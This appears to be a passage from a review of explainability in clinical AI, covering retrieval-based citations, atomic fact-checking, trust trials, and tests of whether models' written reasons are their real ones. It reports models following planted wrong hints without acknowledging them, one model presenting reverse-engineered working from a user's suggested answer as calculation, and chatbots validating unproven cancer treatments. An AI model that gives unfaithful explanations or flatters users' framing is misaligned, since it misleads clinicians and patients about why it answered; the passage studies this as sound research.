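Suppose Ruth's doctor asks such a system how to treat her clot and for how long. The system has already split its library of guidelines into passages and converted each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for passages with similar meanings. It converts the doctor's question the same way and finds the passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's. It then gives the language model the question and these passages, with an instruction to answer only from them. The model writes the answer and lists the passages it used.

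In CORA, the dermatology system that Chanda and colleagues built, one language model plans the search and may split the question into two or three narrower ones. It retrieves the 50 closest passages and judges whether they are enough to answer the question. If not, it states what is missing and searches again, for up to three rounds. A ranking program then passes the ten best passages to the model that writes the answer.

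None of these steps checks the finished answer. The model itself reports which passages it used, and that report can be wrong, like anything else it writes. In an invented reply about Ruth, the model recommends apixaban, a blood thinner, at 10 mg twice a day for a week and then 5 mg twice a day, and cites a passage that gives those doses. It also recommends six months of treatment because the clot followed surgery, and cites a passage on the length of treatment. But the recommended length in that passage is three months for a clot with a temporary cause such as surgery, and often longer for a clot without one. The link opens the correct page of the guideline, but following the model's advice would expose Ruth to a higher risk of bleeding for three extra months.

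### Checking one claim at a time

Atomic fact-checking adds a check after the answer. Vladika, Domres and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking*, describe a version for cancer guidelines. An atomic fact is the smallest piece of an answer that makes sense alone and that someone could verify. The system works in five steps:

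1. It writes a source-linked answer in the usual way.
2. It splits the answer into atomic facts, typically about seven.
3. For each fact, it searches the guidelines again, reads the seven closest passages and labels the fact TRUE or FALSE.
4. It rewrites each false fact and checks it again, up to three times.
5. It rewrites the whole answer with the corrected facts.

Ruth's answer would split like this:

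| Atomic fact | Checked against | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Apixaban is a treatment for pulmonary embolism | Guideline | TRUE |
| The dose is 10 mg twice a day for the first week | Guideline | TRUE |
| The dose is then 5 mg twice a day | Guideline | TRUE |
| Ruth's clot followed surgery | The doctor's question | TRUE |
| A clot that follows surgery needs six months of treatment | Guideline | FALSE, changed to three months |

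The fourth fact is about the patient, and no guideline could confirm it, so the system treats the question as a source too. Searching again for each fact also helps, because a search for "treatment of embolism" may return mostly passages about drugs, while a search for the fifth fact returns passages about duration. Vladika and colleagues found that searching again worked better than reusing the first set of passages.

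The check covers only the claims in the answer, so it would not notice if the model left out a warning that a blood thinner is riskier soon after an operation. Its two labels also don't fit claims that the guidelines don't cover, such as a remark that Ruth can take the tablets with food. *MedRAGChecker* (2026), a similar system, has a third label for claims that the evidence neither supports nor contradicts.

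The checker also misses more than half of the wrong facts. On 60 test questions about prostate and breast cancer, it found 47 percent of them, and every fact it rejected was wrong. On 40 real cases from a tumour board, a meeting where specialists agree on a cancer patient's treatment, it found 46 percent, and 85 percent of its rejections were justified. The final answer improved in 10 percent of the test questions and got worse in none. In the tumour-board cases, it improved in half and got worse in 7.5 percent. The improvement in the tumour-board cases is the most impressive result but the least independently rated, because one scientist on the team judged those answers under supervision.

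According to the abstract, the system detects up to 80 percent of hallucinations, or statements the model made up. The system's main version, which ran on GPT-4o, detected 50, 38 and 25 percent on the three sets of cancer questions. Hallucinations were only 1 or 2 percent of the facts, so each figure depends on a handful of cases. In an earlier version of the article, Vladika, Domres and colleagues (2025) attribute the 80 percent to a different model, MedGemma, on the questions the team had used to refine its prompts.

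According to the earlier version, checking and rewriting takes about ten times as much text processing as writing the first answer, so it is slower and costs more. When the system linked a fact to guideline passages, its first choice was the best match 75 percent of the time, so a doctor who opens only the first link would see the wrong passage about one time in four. The best match was among its top three choices 91.9 percent of the time. On a benchmark of guideline questions, asking GPT-4o to criticise and revise its own answer improved the score by 2.9 points, compared with 1.1 for fact-checking, although smaller models gained more from fact-checking. However, self-criticism gives the doctor no passages to read.

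### Trials that measured trust

Adams, Marx and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in a randomised trial, reported in *Atomic Fact-Checking Increases Clinician Trust in Large Language Model Recommendations*. The 356 clinicians gave 7,476 ratings of their trust in AI recommendations for cancer treatment. Splitting the recommendations into claims with links to guidelines raised the share of clinicians expressing trust from 26.9 to 66.5 percent. The effect was large, with a Cohen's d (the difference between two averages divided by the usual spread of the ratings) of 0.94. More traditional ways of making a recommendation transparent had smaller effects, with a d of 0.25 to 0.50. Six of the trial's eleven authors had also worked on Vladika's system.

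Whether this rise in trust is good depends on whether the recommendations are right. Suppose 80 of 100 are right, and clinicians trust right and wrong ones equally. At 26.9 percent, they would trust about 22 right recommendations and 5 wrong ones. At 66.5 percent, they would trust about 53 right and 13 wrong. The format helps separate right recommendations from wrong ones only if the checker or the clinicians catch errors, and Vladika's checker labeled more than half of the wrong facts TRUE. Clinicians may also be less suspicious of an error that has passed a check.

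*Superhuman performance on urology board questions using an explainable language model* describes UroBot, a chatbot that combines OpenAI's GPT models with a search of the European Association of Urology's guidelines. It puts references in the text and shows a preview of each source. *Enhancing clinicians' trust in large language models via transparent source attribution* (Carl, Hetz and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 30 urologists compared UroBot with ChatGPT over ten rounds of cancer cases.

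| Urologists' assessment | UroBot | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendation | 73% | 50% |
| Sources attributed | 74% | 30% |
| Sources verifiable | 84% | 35% |

The urologists also trusted UroBot more. But UroBot gave better recommendations as well as better references, so the trial cannot show how much of the extra trust came from the references. If the correctness and verifiability figures are shares of the same answers, at least 11 percent of UroBot's answers were wrong but had verifiable sources. Urologists could have caught these mistakes by following the links, but Carl and colleagues did not measure whether anyone changed a decision.

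In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (Yan, Fang and colleagues, 2026), three physicians judged answers to 315 cases from OpenAI's o3 model, with and without tools such as literature search. For a patient with a racing heart and poorly controlled asthma, the model without tools recommended adenosine, the standard first drug. With tools, it found guidance against using adenosine in asthma and correctly recommended verapamil. The physicians preferred the reasoning with visible tool use in 84 percent of all cases and 90 percent of treatment cases. They also gave their top ranking to some wrong answers.

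Yan and colleagues measured reliance partly by whether the physician would adopt the recommendation without checking the literature much, so an answer that shows its evidence does best on this criterion when physicians don't need to look at that evidence.

### Decisions with CORA

Chanda and colleagues measured how physicians used the evidence. In their study, 46 physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After the physician gave a first answer, CORA showed its own answer and the texts it cited. The physician marked whether each text supported CORA's answer, regardless of whether that answer seemed right, and could change their own answer only afterward. CORA gave no written argument, so the cited texts were its only explanation.

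The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and lost 23 right ones. The main finding concerns the cases where the physician and CORA disagreed and one of them was right:

| | At least one citation seemed to support CORA's answer | No citation seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician wrong at first: physician switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
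| CORA wrong, physician right at first: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Physicians gave up the right answer in 15 of 23 cases when a citation seemed to support a wrong one, but almost always kept their own answer when no citation did. Chanda and colleagues call this grounding miscalibration, meaning that the evidence looks stronger than it is. They suspect it is caused by passages that are about the right disease or drug but don't establish the answer, like the passage on the length of Ruth's treatment.

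The physicians had good reason to take the citations seriously. CORA was right in 121 of the 144 disagreements (84 percent) where a citation seemed supportive, and in 50 of the 75 (67 percent) where none did. Apparent support was a real but weak clue, and physicians may have read too much into its absence. They rejected 33 right answers that lacked a supporting citation, more than twice the 15 they gave up for wrong answers that looked well supported.

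The clue is even weaker when every wrong answer is counted. The published figures imply that CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions, and that the physician saw a supporting citation in 46 of those. In 23 of the 46, the physician's initial answer was also wrong, and the two reliance ratios leave these 23 cases out.

The comparison was not randomised. Physicians rated the citations after seeing CORA's answer, and those who already doubted their own choice may have judged the passage more generously. Their doubt would then explain both the rating and the switch. The groups are also small. The 95 percent interval is 17 to 53 percent for the 8 of 23 and 79 to 100 percent for the 23 of 25, so the difference is probably not due to chance, but its size is very uncertain. Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment that would pair right and wrong answers with citations that support them, citations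 that only match the topic, citations that contradict them, or no citations.

Every physician saw citations, so the study also cannot show whether the citations caused the gain in accuracy. Some physicians might have corrected themselves just by thinking again, or after seeing CORA's answer without citations.

The choice of questions also favoured CORA. Chanda and colleagues used only the 2,207 of 4,855 questions (45 percent) for which the search rated its results as sufficient. A product in a clinic would have to handle the rest. However, the physicians could not see which guideline or textbook a passage came from. This may have made the study harder on CORA than a real clinic would be, because a familiar name might have made a weak passage more persuasive.

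Adams and colleagues had the stronger design, with random assignment and nearly eight times as many clinicians, but they measured trust, not decisions. Their result meets clinicians' stated need for a connection to guidelines they trust, and it would be useful to a hospital that wants its staff to use a system. It also fits United States law, which considers whether a clinician can review the basis of a recommendation. The first two needs on the patients' list, an accurate answer and a clinician who can overrule a wrong one, depend on decisions. CORA partly meets the first, since accuracy rose. But when CORA was wrong, physicians who had the right answer kept it only 65 percent of the time.

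### How often citations support the claim

Physicians could rely on citations more safely if citations were usually sound. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, separates three questions: whether the source is real, whether it backs up the statement, and whether it suits the reader's situation and the decision they face. The D-dimer source cited in Ruth's case is real and backs up the statement, but it doesn't suit her situation because the test can't rule out a clot in someone at her level of risk.

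A model that cites from memory often cites sources that do not exist. In the urology trial, 28 percent of ChatGPT's citations did not exist or were out of date. In *Med-V1*, Jin, Fang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o and GPT-5 answer 40 medical questions with citations but without a search. In the five ordinary reference styles, such as APA, between 45 and 83 percent of the citations led to a real article in PubMed, the main index of medical research. Of those, between 43 and 56 percent did not even partly support the claim, and GPT-5 did no better than GPT-4o. If 70 percent of citations lead to an article and half of those articles support the claim, only about a third of the citations are useful.

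These figures are approximate. A small language model judged the support from titles and abstracts, so it would miss support that appears only in the body of an article.

People also miscite sources. Jin and colleagues ran the same tool on 57,000 citations in clinical guidelines from 2015 to 2025, and it flagged about 5 percent as contradicting the guideline's statement. They checked 100 of the flagged citations and confirmed 32, which suggests that around 1.5 percent of the citations contradict the statement outright. This rate excludes citations that merely fail to support the statement. A source-linked answer can repeat a guideline's citation errors even when it quotes the guideline accurately.

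Retrieval mostly solves the first problem, since the system cites documents it has retrieved, but the second remains. In 2025, the SourceCheckup project used a language model to compare medical answers with the web pages they cited, and found that at least half of the answers lacked full support. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, set 14 newer models a stricter task. They gave the models the relevant sections of four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes, and told them to attach a word-for-word quote to every claim in their answers to 222 questions.

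Most models attached a genuine quote to over 90 percent of their claims, but the share of claims the quotes fully supported ranged from 13 percent for GPT-4.1 mini to 78 percent for GPT-5 mini. Claude Opus 5 attached a genuine quote to 98 percent of its claims, and the quotes fully supported 37 percent. In one answer, it advised low-dose aspirin for a pregnant woman from 12 weeks' gestation to reduce her risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure. The quote covered the drug, dose and purpose but not the 12 weeks, so a doctor could not have used it to confirm when to start.

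When Zhang and colleagues had another model search the same guideline sections for better quotes, it found most of the missing support, and the share of Opus 5's claims that were fully supported rose to 85 percent. Opus 5's main fault was quoting too little rather than inventing facts. Asking for quotes that covered every point of a claim also helped most models, but some claims still lacked full support. The questions were easy in one respect, because the researchers generated each one from a guideline passage that contained the answer.

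Consumer products do worse. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) put 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026 and examined the AI Overviews, the summaries above the search results. The cited pages supported an estimated 57 percent (45 to 69) of the statements whose citations could be checked. Of all statements, 21 percent were factual claims with no citation. When one parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head, the Overview advised keeping the child awake, which none of the cited pages recommended.

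Overviews cited no sources for 18 percent of the questions that Agnoli and colleagues classed as high-risk, where a wrong answer could do patients the most harm, compared with 6 percent of the low-risk ones.

A language model also graded the Overviews against criteria written by physicians, and the grades were unrelated to how well the citations supported the text. Overviews with no sources earned 40 percent of the points for accuracy and completeness, and those with sources earned 39 percent. Omissions, which neither a citation nor an atomic fact-check would reveal, accounted for 89 percent of the lost accuracy points.

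This seems to conflict with the CORA study, where answers were right 93 percent of the time when most of the physicians rating them saw a supporting citation, and 66 percent of the time otherwise. The two systems may work differently. CORA's model was told to answer only from the passages it received. Agnoli and colleagues suggest that Google's model may rely mainly on what it learned in training, or may write its answer first and then find pages that agree with it. They note that telling these explanations apart would require comparing the model's answers with and without retrieval.

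## Whether the stated reasons are the model's real reasons

A system that writes its answer and then finds pages that agree with it may also produce its reasons to fit the answer. An LLM writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and computes each one from all the text before it, so reasons written after the answer cannot have caused it. Reasons written before the answer can influence it, but the model still computes the answer from the whole prompt as well, and may already favour one diagnosis before it writes the first step. Training doesn't solve this problem, because nobody has a record of a model's true reasons to train it on. The model learns instead from explanations that people wrote or liked, and people like explanations that make sense.

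Ruth's doctor would therefore read much the same paragraph about the calf and the operation whether the model had based its answer on those findings or on the use of a portable X-ray machine. Reading the paragraph more carefully would not show which, but an experiment might.

### Adding a cue

The usual experiment adds a detail that should not decide the answer. Suppose a multiple-choice question describes Ruth's findings and the model chooses embolism. The experimenters then add a line to her record, "Triage code: pneumonia", which the hospital's software enters for every breathless patient. The model now chooses pneumonia and cites the pale patch and the sharp pain on breathing in. Both findings are real, and a doctor might accept the argument. But both were already in the question when the model chose embolism, and the explanation omits the triage code, which was the only addition.

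Repeating this over many questions gives an acknowledgement rate:

$$\text{acknowledgement rate} = \frac{\text{answers that moved to the cued option, with an explanation that mentions the cue}}{\text{all answers that moved to the cued option}}$$

If the code changes 80 of 200 answers and 20 of those 80 explanations mention it, the rate is 25 percent. The other 120 questions don't count, because omitting a cue that had no effect is correct.

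Answers also change by chance. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, cite a test in which a clinical LLM agent chose a different action in 8.7 percent of pairs of identical runs. If 8 of the 200 answers would have switched to pneumonia without the code, the rate is closer to 20 out of 72, or 28 percent.

Miles Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that planted suggestions could change models' answers without appearing in their explanations. In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic put six kinds of hint into multiple-choice questions for two reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. Explanations that left out the hint were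 longer than those that mentioned it, so length does not show that an explanation is complete.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave the same six kinds of hint to DeepSeek-R1 and 11 other open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The models acknowledged the hints at rates from 39.7 to 89.9 percent, and the rate depended more on a model's family and training than on its size. Hints that stated the user's own opinion, as doctors often do, were among the least acknowledged, at 53.9 percent.

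Young also searched for keywords and found mentions of the hint in about 87.5 percent of the models' working text but only about 28.6 percent of their final answers. Young suggests that the models suppress the acknowledgement, though final answers are also shorter and leave out most of the working. Either way, a doctor who sees only the final answer would miss most of the mentions. The exact rates are uncertain, because three ways of classifying the same 10,276 explanations gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

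### Hints in medical questions

None of those tests was specifically medical. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) gave three commercial models 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, then added a line such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B." When the hint was right, the models scored 99 or 100 percent. The table shows the results when the hint was wrong.

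| Model | Accuracy without a hint | Followed the wrong hint | Accuracy with the wrong hint | Explanations that mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 92% | 74% | 27% | Almost none |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 86% | 80% | 17% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89% | 85% | 15% | Almost none |

Claude mentioned the hint far more often but followed it just as much, so acknowledging a hint doesn't keep it from influencing the answer. The acknowledgement would still let a reader discount the answer.

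A direct statement of the correct answer is a crude cue, and a model trained to follow instructions may reasonably treat it as an instruction. The person who typed it also knows it is there, so the result matters more for cues the reader hasn't seen, such as an old diagnosis that staff have copied forward through a long hospital record. A subtler cue had little effect on the models, which almost never chose option B wrongly after a set of example questions whose correct answer was always B.

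Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the hint test mistakes incomplete explanations for unfaithful ones. A model's computation involves a vast number of small influences, and any readable account must leave most of them out. On reasoning puzzles, many of the explanations that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness, more than half of them for some models. Giving the models more room to write raised the share of explanations that mentioned the hint to up to 90 percent in some settings.

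This is a fair warning against treating a low acknowledgement rate as the rate of false explanations. It is less useful to a doctor, because if the triage code determined Ruth's diagnosis, that is the one influence the doctor needed to see.

### Removing and altering the reasons

A second kind of test checks whether the answer depends on the stated reasons. Afolabi and colleagues had each model give up to five reasons, each with a phrase quoted from the question. They then blanked out one quoted phrase at a time and asked the question again. The answer changed only about 10 percent of the time.

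They take this as a sign that the explanations are often unfaithful, but exam questions usually contain several clues to the same diagnosis. Without the swollen calf, Ruth's recent operation and low oxygen would still suggest a clot, and an honest doctor's answer wouldn't change either. They also report that removals corrected answers more often than they made them wrong, but this compares the share of wrong answers corrected with the share of right answers made wrong, and ChatGPT-5 had only eight wrong answers. Its overall accuracy fell by two points, so the removals made more answers wrong than they corrected.

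*Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test on 14 models, with about 364,000 generated answers. In one example, Llama-3.1-8B correctly chose acetazolamide as the drug that prevents acute mountain sickness. When the researchers changed "acute" to "chronic" in the question, the model still wrote about acute mountain sickness and chose the same drug.

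Across 11 open-weight models, the reasoning did not mention the changed detail and the answer stayed the same in 72.9 percent of edits that changed a detail. Shortening or corrupting the written reasoning changed accuracy by less than two points in 12 of the 14 models. Asking nine of the models to answer without reasoning barely changed the typical model's score.

Two doctors reviewed 197 of the altered questions and judged that the original answer was still defensible in 98.5 percent of them. The models were therefore mostly right not to change their answers, and the 72.9 percent figure depends on whether an explanation should mention the changed detail. It should when a patient's age changes from childhood to old age, but perhaps not when a minor symptom goes from mild to severe. The figure also covers only small open-weight models, because the team tested GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 but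 stored only their answers. The written reasoning probably matters more on harder questions, which a model can't answer in one step.

A model can answer correctly and still give reasons that did not produce the answer. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) reports that on clinical questions, explanations of correct answers often had less causal connection to the answer than explanations of incorrect answers did. A likely cause is that models answer easy questions from memory and don't need the reasoning they write.

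### Reading the abstract or recognising the trial

The same question arises when a model summarises a cancer trial, because it might take the result from the abstract or from its memory of the trial, which was probably in its training data. *Evidence Use and Identifier-Conditioned Prior Knowledge in Large Language Model Classification* (2026), by radiation oncologists in Switzerland, describes a way to separate the two. They asked GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.5 whether each of 250 published cancer trials had met its main goal. They then removed information step by step, and finally edited the abstracts to reverse the result.

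| What the models saw | Accuracy of the three models |
|---|---|
| Title and abstract | 96–97% |
| Title alone | 79–88% |
| Only the DOI, the article's identification code | 63–67% |
| Title and abstract with the result reversed | 96–99%, scored against the reversed result |
| The reversed version with the real DOI | 95–99%, scored against the reversed result |

Always guessing "positive" would have scored 58.4 percent, and only GPT-5.2 did clearly better from the identification code alone, so the code helped little. Just 13 of the 250 titles needed editing to reverse the result, so few of them gave it away, yet the models were right about most trials from the title alone. They must have recognised some trials or picked up clues in the wording. When the abstract contradicted what they might have remembered, they followed the abstract.

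This is good news for source-linked answers, but the experiment has two limits. An abstract usually contains a sentence that gives the result, while the evidence about a patient is scattered through a record and seldom settles the question. The models were also restricted to one-word replies, so the experiment couldn't show whether they would have pointed out that a famous trial had the wrong result, which a doctor would want to know.

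### The wording of a cancer question

Patients add cues without meaning to. Asking "This herbal remedy is safe, right?" shows the model which answer they hope for. In *Validation Bias in Large Language Model Responses to Cancer Treatment Queries*, Kouzy, Vinjamuri and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 15 standard and 15 alternative cancer treatments. Each conversation had five messages, and each message had two versions that differed by only a word or two, such as "effective" and "ineffective".

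When the questions went against the medical evidence, by favouring an alternative treatment or doubting a standard one, 14.4 percent of conversations were unsafe, compared with 5.1 percent when the questions agreed with it. A conversation counted as unsafe if it had a low safety score or a critical failure, such as endorsing something harmful.

The gap comes partly from the last message, which asked for promotional text for a blog, because advertising mastectomy does little harm compared with advertising an unproven cure. Of the 111 conversations with a critical failure, 105 involved that request. The score for medical accuracy fell much less, from 2.80 to 2.68 out of 3. An AI judge gave the scores, and its overall verdict matched the human one in only 72.7 percent of the pilot conversations. The models date from 2024 and 2025. Their unsafe rates ranged from 0.8 to 36.8 percent, so the choice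 of chatbot mattered more than the framing.

Conversations were safer when the model could see the earlier messages (5.2 percent unsafe) than when each message stood alone (14.7 percent). A patient who opens a new chat for every question loses that benefit. Kouzy and colleagues did not check whether the answers mentioned the influence of the wording, but a patient who sees only one answer cannot tell that a neutral question would have produced a better one.

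### Looking inside the model

All of these experiments change the input text and observe the output. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a study from Anthropic, instead examines the calculations in between, using Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from October 2024.

A language model contains layers of neurons, simple units that each output a number. One neuron usually responds to several unrelated things, so a list of active neurons is nearly impossible to interpret. The researchers trained a second network to reproduce the neurons' output using 30 million replacement units, called features, with only a few active at a time. A feature often responds to one recognisable thing, and the researchers label it by looking at the passages of text that activate it most.

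For a particular prompt, they then calculate how much each active feature contributes to the others and to the next word. They draw the result as an attribution graph, with features as points and influences as arrows. They remove the points that matter little and group similar ones by hand.

The graph describes the substitute network, so it is only a hypothesis about the real model. To test it, researchers force a group of features in the real model far below their normal activity and check whether the answer changes as the graph predicts.

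The medical example is a 32-year-old woman who is 30 weeks pregnant and has severe pain in the upper right of her abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure is 162/98 and her liver enzymes are slightly raised. The model was asked which one other symptom a doctor should ask about. Its two most likely answers were visual disturbances and protein in the urine, both signs of pre-eclampsia, which the prompt never mentions.

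The graph had four parts:

1. Features for the pregnancy, the abdominal pain, the headache, the blood pressure and the liver tests became active.
2. Together they activated features for pre-eclampsia. Pregnancy contributed most, then blood pressure, and the other findings less.
3. Features for disorders of the gallbladder and bile ducts, which could also explain the pain, became active at the same time.
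4. The pre-eclampsia features activated features for its other signs, including the two likeliest answers.

The researchers then suppressed the pre-eclampsia features. The features for other signs of pre-eclampsia also became inactive, and the symptom the model was most likely to ask about became decreased appetite, which is common in gallbladder disease, the model's second diagnosis.

After its original answer, the model had also written that the case strongly suggested pre-eclampsia, so the tracing supports the main point of its written rationale. In another case, a man of 45 had fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles, and the model recommended asking about chest pain. Its stated reason was that chest pain would change the urgency and the diagnosis. In the graph, the swollen ankles and breathlessness contributed to features for heart failure, but the symptoms contributed only weakly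 to features for a blocked coronary artery. Lindsey and colleagues couldn't tell whether the model had compared the two diagnoses at all.

They also found an unfaithful explanation, though in arithmetic rather than medicine. The model had to find the cosine of 23,423, which it can't calculate unaided, and multiply it by five. The user had suggested that the final answer was 4. The written working looked like ordinary calculation, but the graph showed that the model had divided the user's 4 by five and presented the result, 0.8, as the cosine.

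### How much the tracing covers

Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying account for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples are successes. Even these accounts capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms, including, according to Anthropic, on short, simple prompts. The method also does not explain the model's attention, the part that selects which earlier words to use, so in the arithmetic example it could not show why the model picked up the user's suggestion.

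So Ruth's doctor could conclude little from a graph with no trace of the portable X-ray machine. Lindsey and colleagues say that in safety checks generally, finding nothing would be only modest evidence that nothing is there. A practised researcher usually needs one or two hours to understand a graph, and more to test it. The method also needs access to the model's internal numbers, which the companies behind the leading commercial models don't publish.

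Developers often make medical models by training a general model further on medical text. In *Efficient Transcoder Adaptation for Fine-Tuned Models*, Tan, Xue and colleagues (2026) found that features built for the original model failed almost completely on the retrained one. They adapted the features with about 0.2 hours of computing on one powerful chip, compared with about 210 hours to build new ones.

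The researchers then compared a small model, Gemma 2 2B, before and after medical training, on a patient with fever, weight loss and thrush. Before training, the graph had a correct direct link from those symptoms to HIV. It also had a chain from fever to flu to pneumococcal infection to tuberculosis, which outweighed the link to HIV. That chain was false, because a different bacterium causes tuberculosis. After training, the model reached HIV through features for opportunistic infection and immune deficiency. This is one case, and the researchers separated right from wrong reasoning by hand in only ten. Medical training raised the model's accuracy on a diagnosis benchmark only from 51 to 52 percent.

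### Race inside the model and in its answers

Hidden reasons matter most when they involve bias, since no doctor wants a patient's race to change a judgement it has no bearing on. In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) looked for representations of race in two Gemma 2 models using sparse autoencoders, which also break a model's internal state into features. They ran the models on hospital discharge summaries and found the feature in each model that best predicted whether the patient was Black, even though only 4.3 percent of the summaries mention race. The feature responded to "African American", but also to cocaine use, gunshot wounds and incarceration.

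They then raised this feature artificially while the models judged whether 500 patients might become belligerent. The share judged at risk rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger. Raising a feature for white patients changed the share by −1 and +9 points, respectively. None of the written explanations gave race as a reason. In one example, the model stated that the patient was African American, because the prompt required it to state a race, and then justified its answer by citing stress, anxiety and psychiatric medication.

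The sizes of these effects mean little for ordinary use, because Ahsan and Wallace chose how far to raise the feature partly by how many patients the model then classed as at risk. Because the feature responds to gunshot wounds, raising it may also introduce the idea of violence directly, in which case race would not be the whole cause. It is still striking that the explanations don't mention race.

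Suppressing the feature reduced stereotypes in a simple task. When the smaller model invented patients with cocaine abuse, 88 percent of them were Black. That share fell to 64 percent with an instruction to avoid stereotypes and to 46 percent with the feature suppressed. On realistic tasks with patient notes, suppressing it helped much less.

Young and Matthews looked only at the models' answers. They gave 17 models, in 24 configurations, the same pain cases with the patient's race and sex changed, either stated or suggested by a name. None of 1,386 comparisons showed a significant difference after they corrected for the number of tests. The results rule out all but small differences in how severe the models judged the pain to be, but the first set of tests could have missed a difference of about 20 percentage points in opioid decisions. The choice of model mattered far more. For the same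 white male patient, between 6 and 93 percent of responses chose the high opioid dose, depending on the model.

The two results are compatible. A model can contain an association that doesn't affect its answers on a particular task, and one set of pain cases can't show whether it would affect answers on other tasks. A hospital would want both kinds of test, and neither uses the model's written reasons.

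### Whether an unfaithful reason is still useful

Xu, Gao and colleagues distinguish decorative reasoning, which doesn't drive the answer, from unfaithful reasoning, which also misdescribes what drove it. Their tests show that much of the reasoning is decorative, but not that it is unfaithful. They point out that decorative reasoning may still help a reader check the answer.

This reply has a lot of merit. A reader can check a proof without knowing how its author found it. If a model writes that Ruth's operation, calf and oxygen level suggest a clot, each of those claims is true or false regardless of what the model computed, and the reminder helps a doctor who had forgotten about her calf.

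But a medical argument is rarely a proof. The findings for embolism don't exclude pneumonia, so the decision depends on how much weight each finding deserves and on what the argument leaves out. The model in the invented test wrote a reasonable case for pneumonia when the triage code changed. A doctor should therefore judge a written reason by the content they can check, and not treat the fact that the model gave a reason as evidence that the answer is reliable.

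The reply also depends on the reader checking the stated reasons. The radiologists who read GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning accepted correct diagnoses about as often when the reasoning was flawed as when it was sound. A patient at home usually lacks the knowledge to check. Checking also would not reveal that a patient's race caused a judgement if the text never mentions race. The reply is strongest for a doctor working carefully in her own field, and does little for a patient or for a hospital that wants to know whether a system treats its patients equally.

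A hospital could test whether a model's stated reasons are its real ones by changing details of a case and asking again. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) argues that only this kind of test will work, since a checklist can verify what a rationale contains but not why the model wrote it. It also notes that nobody has yet built a faithfulness test for free-text notes that follow a patient over time, which are typical of clinical work.

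### Needs and methods

The table compares the stated needs of clinicians (C) and patients (P) with what five methods now supply. It combines needs that both groups share.

| Need | Written reasons | Citations | Feature scores | Confidence figures | Internal tracing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy for similar patients (C, P) | No | No | No | Only with tests on similar patients | No |
| How far to rely on this answer (C) | Poor guide: persuasive when wrong | Weak clue | No | Yes, if calibrated | Not yet |
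| Reasons in medical terms or plain language (C, P) | Yes | Partly, in the source's language | Partly, for clinicians | No | For researchers only |
| How the model reached its answer (C) | Unreliable | Shows what it retrieved, not what it used | Partly, for simpler models | No | Partly, for some short prompts |
| What to do next (C, P) | Yes, but may be wrong | Yes, where a guideline covers the case | No | No | No |
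| What would change the answer (P) | Can suggest it; asking again tests it | Sometimes, in a guideline's conditions | Partly | No | Partly, in experiments |
| The whole patient (C, P) | Only what the user enters | No | Only recorded data | No | No |
| A short display (C) | Seldom | Yes, until the reader opens the links | Yes | Yes | No |
| A link to trusted guidelines (C) | No | Yes, though support varies | No | No | No |
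| Equal care for different groups (C, P) | No | No | Can flag a listed characteristic | Only with figures for each group | Can reveal associations |
| Help over the course of an illness (P) | Partly, in conversation | Partly | No | No | No |

Feature scores are computed from the model, but they reveal less about its real reasons than that suggests. Afolabi and colleagues note that SHAP and similar methods show which inputs moved a prediction but not what the model has learned to associate with them. A high score for Ruth's X-ray would not reveal that the model was relying on which machine took it.

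Mesinovic and colleagues propose that clinical decision support should give step-by-step reasons checked against guidelines, and that full transparency and auditability should be required only of systems that act with more autonomy. Combining the first two columns in this way would meet most of the clinicians' practical needs but leave the fourth row almost as empty as it is now.

The table leaves out the needs that no display can meet, such as an independent clinician with the final say, disclosure of AI use and clear responsibility for mistakes. Hospitals and lawmakers would have to meet those.

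## The ethical dispute over requiring explanation

No current method reliably shows why a complex model gave a particular answer, so a hospital that required such explanations would have to do without some useful systems. Ethicists disagree about whether hospitals should require them.

An example makes their arguments easier to judge. Suppose the scan that confirmed Ruth's clot also shows the pale patch in her right lung, and the software that reads the scan labels the patch as probably cancer without giving a reason. Her doctor tells her this and suggests a needle biopsy. Ruth would have to stop her blood thinner for the biopsy, which is dangerous so soon after a clot. She could instead wait and have a second scan, because lung tissue that has died beyond a clot can look like a tumour but usually shrinks over the following weeks. If the patch is cancer, waiting would delay her treatment.

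### Consent, responsibility and choice

*Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Amann, Blasimme and colleagues, 2020) argues that clinical decision support should be explainable, meaning that a person can reconstruct why the system made its predictions. The paper appeals to four principles that medical ethicists often use: autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice.

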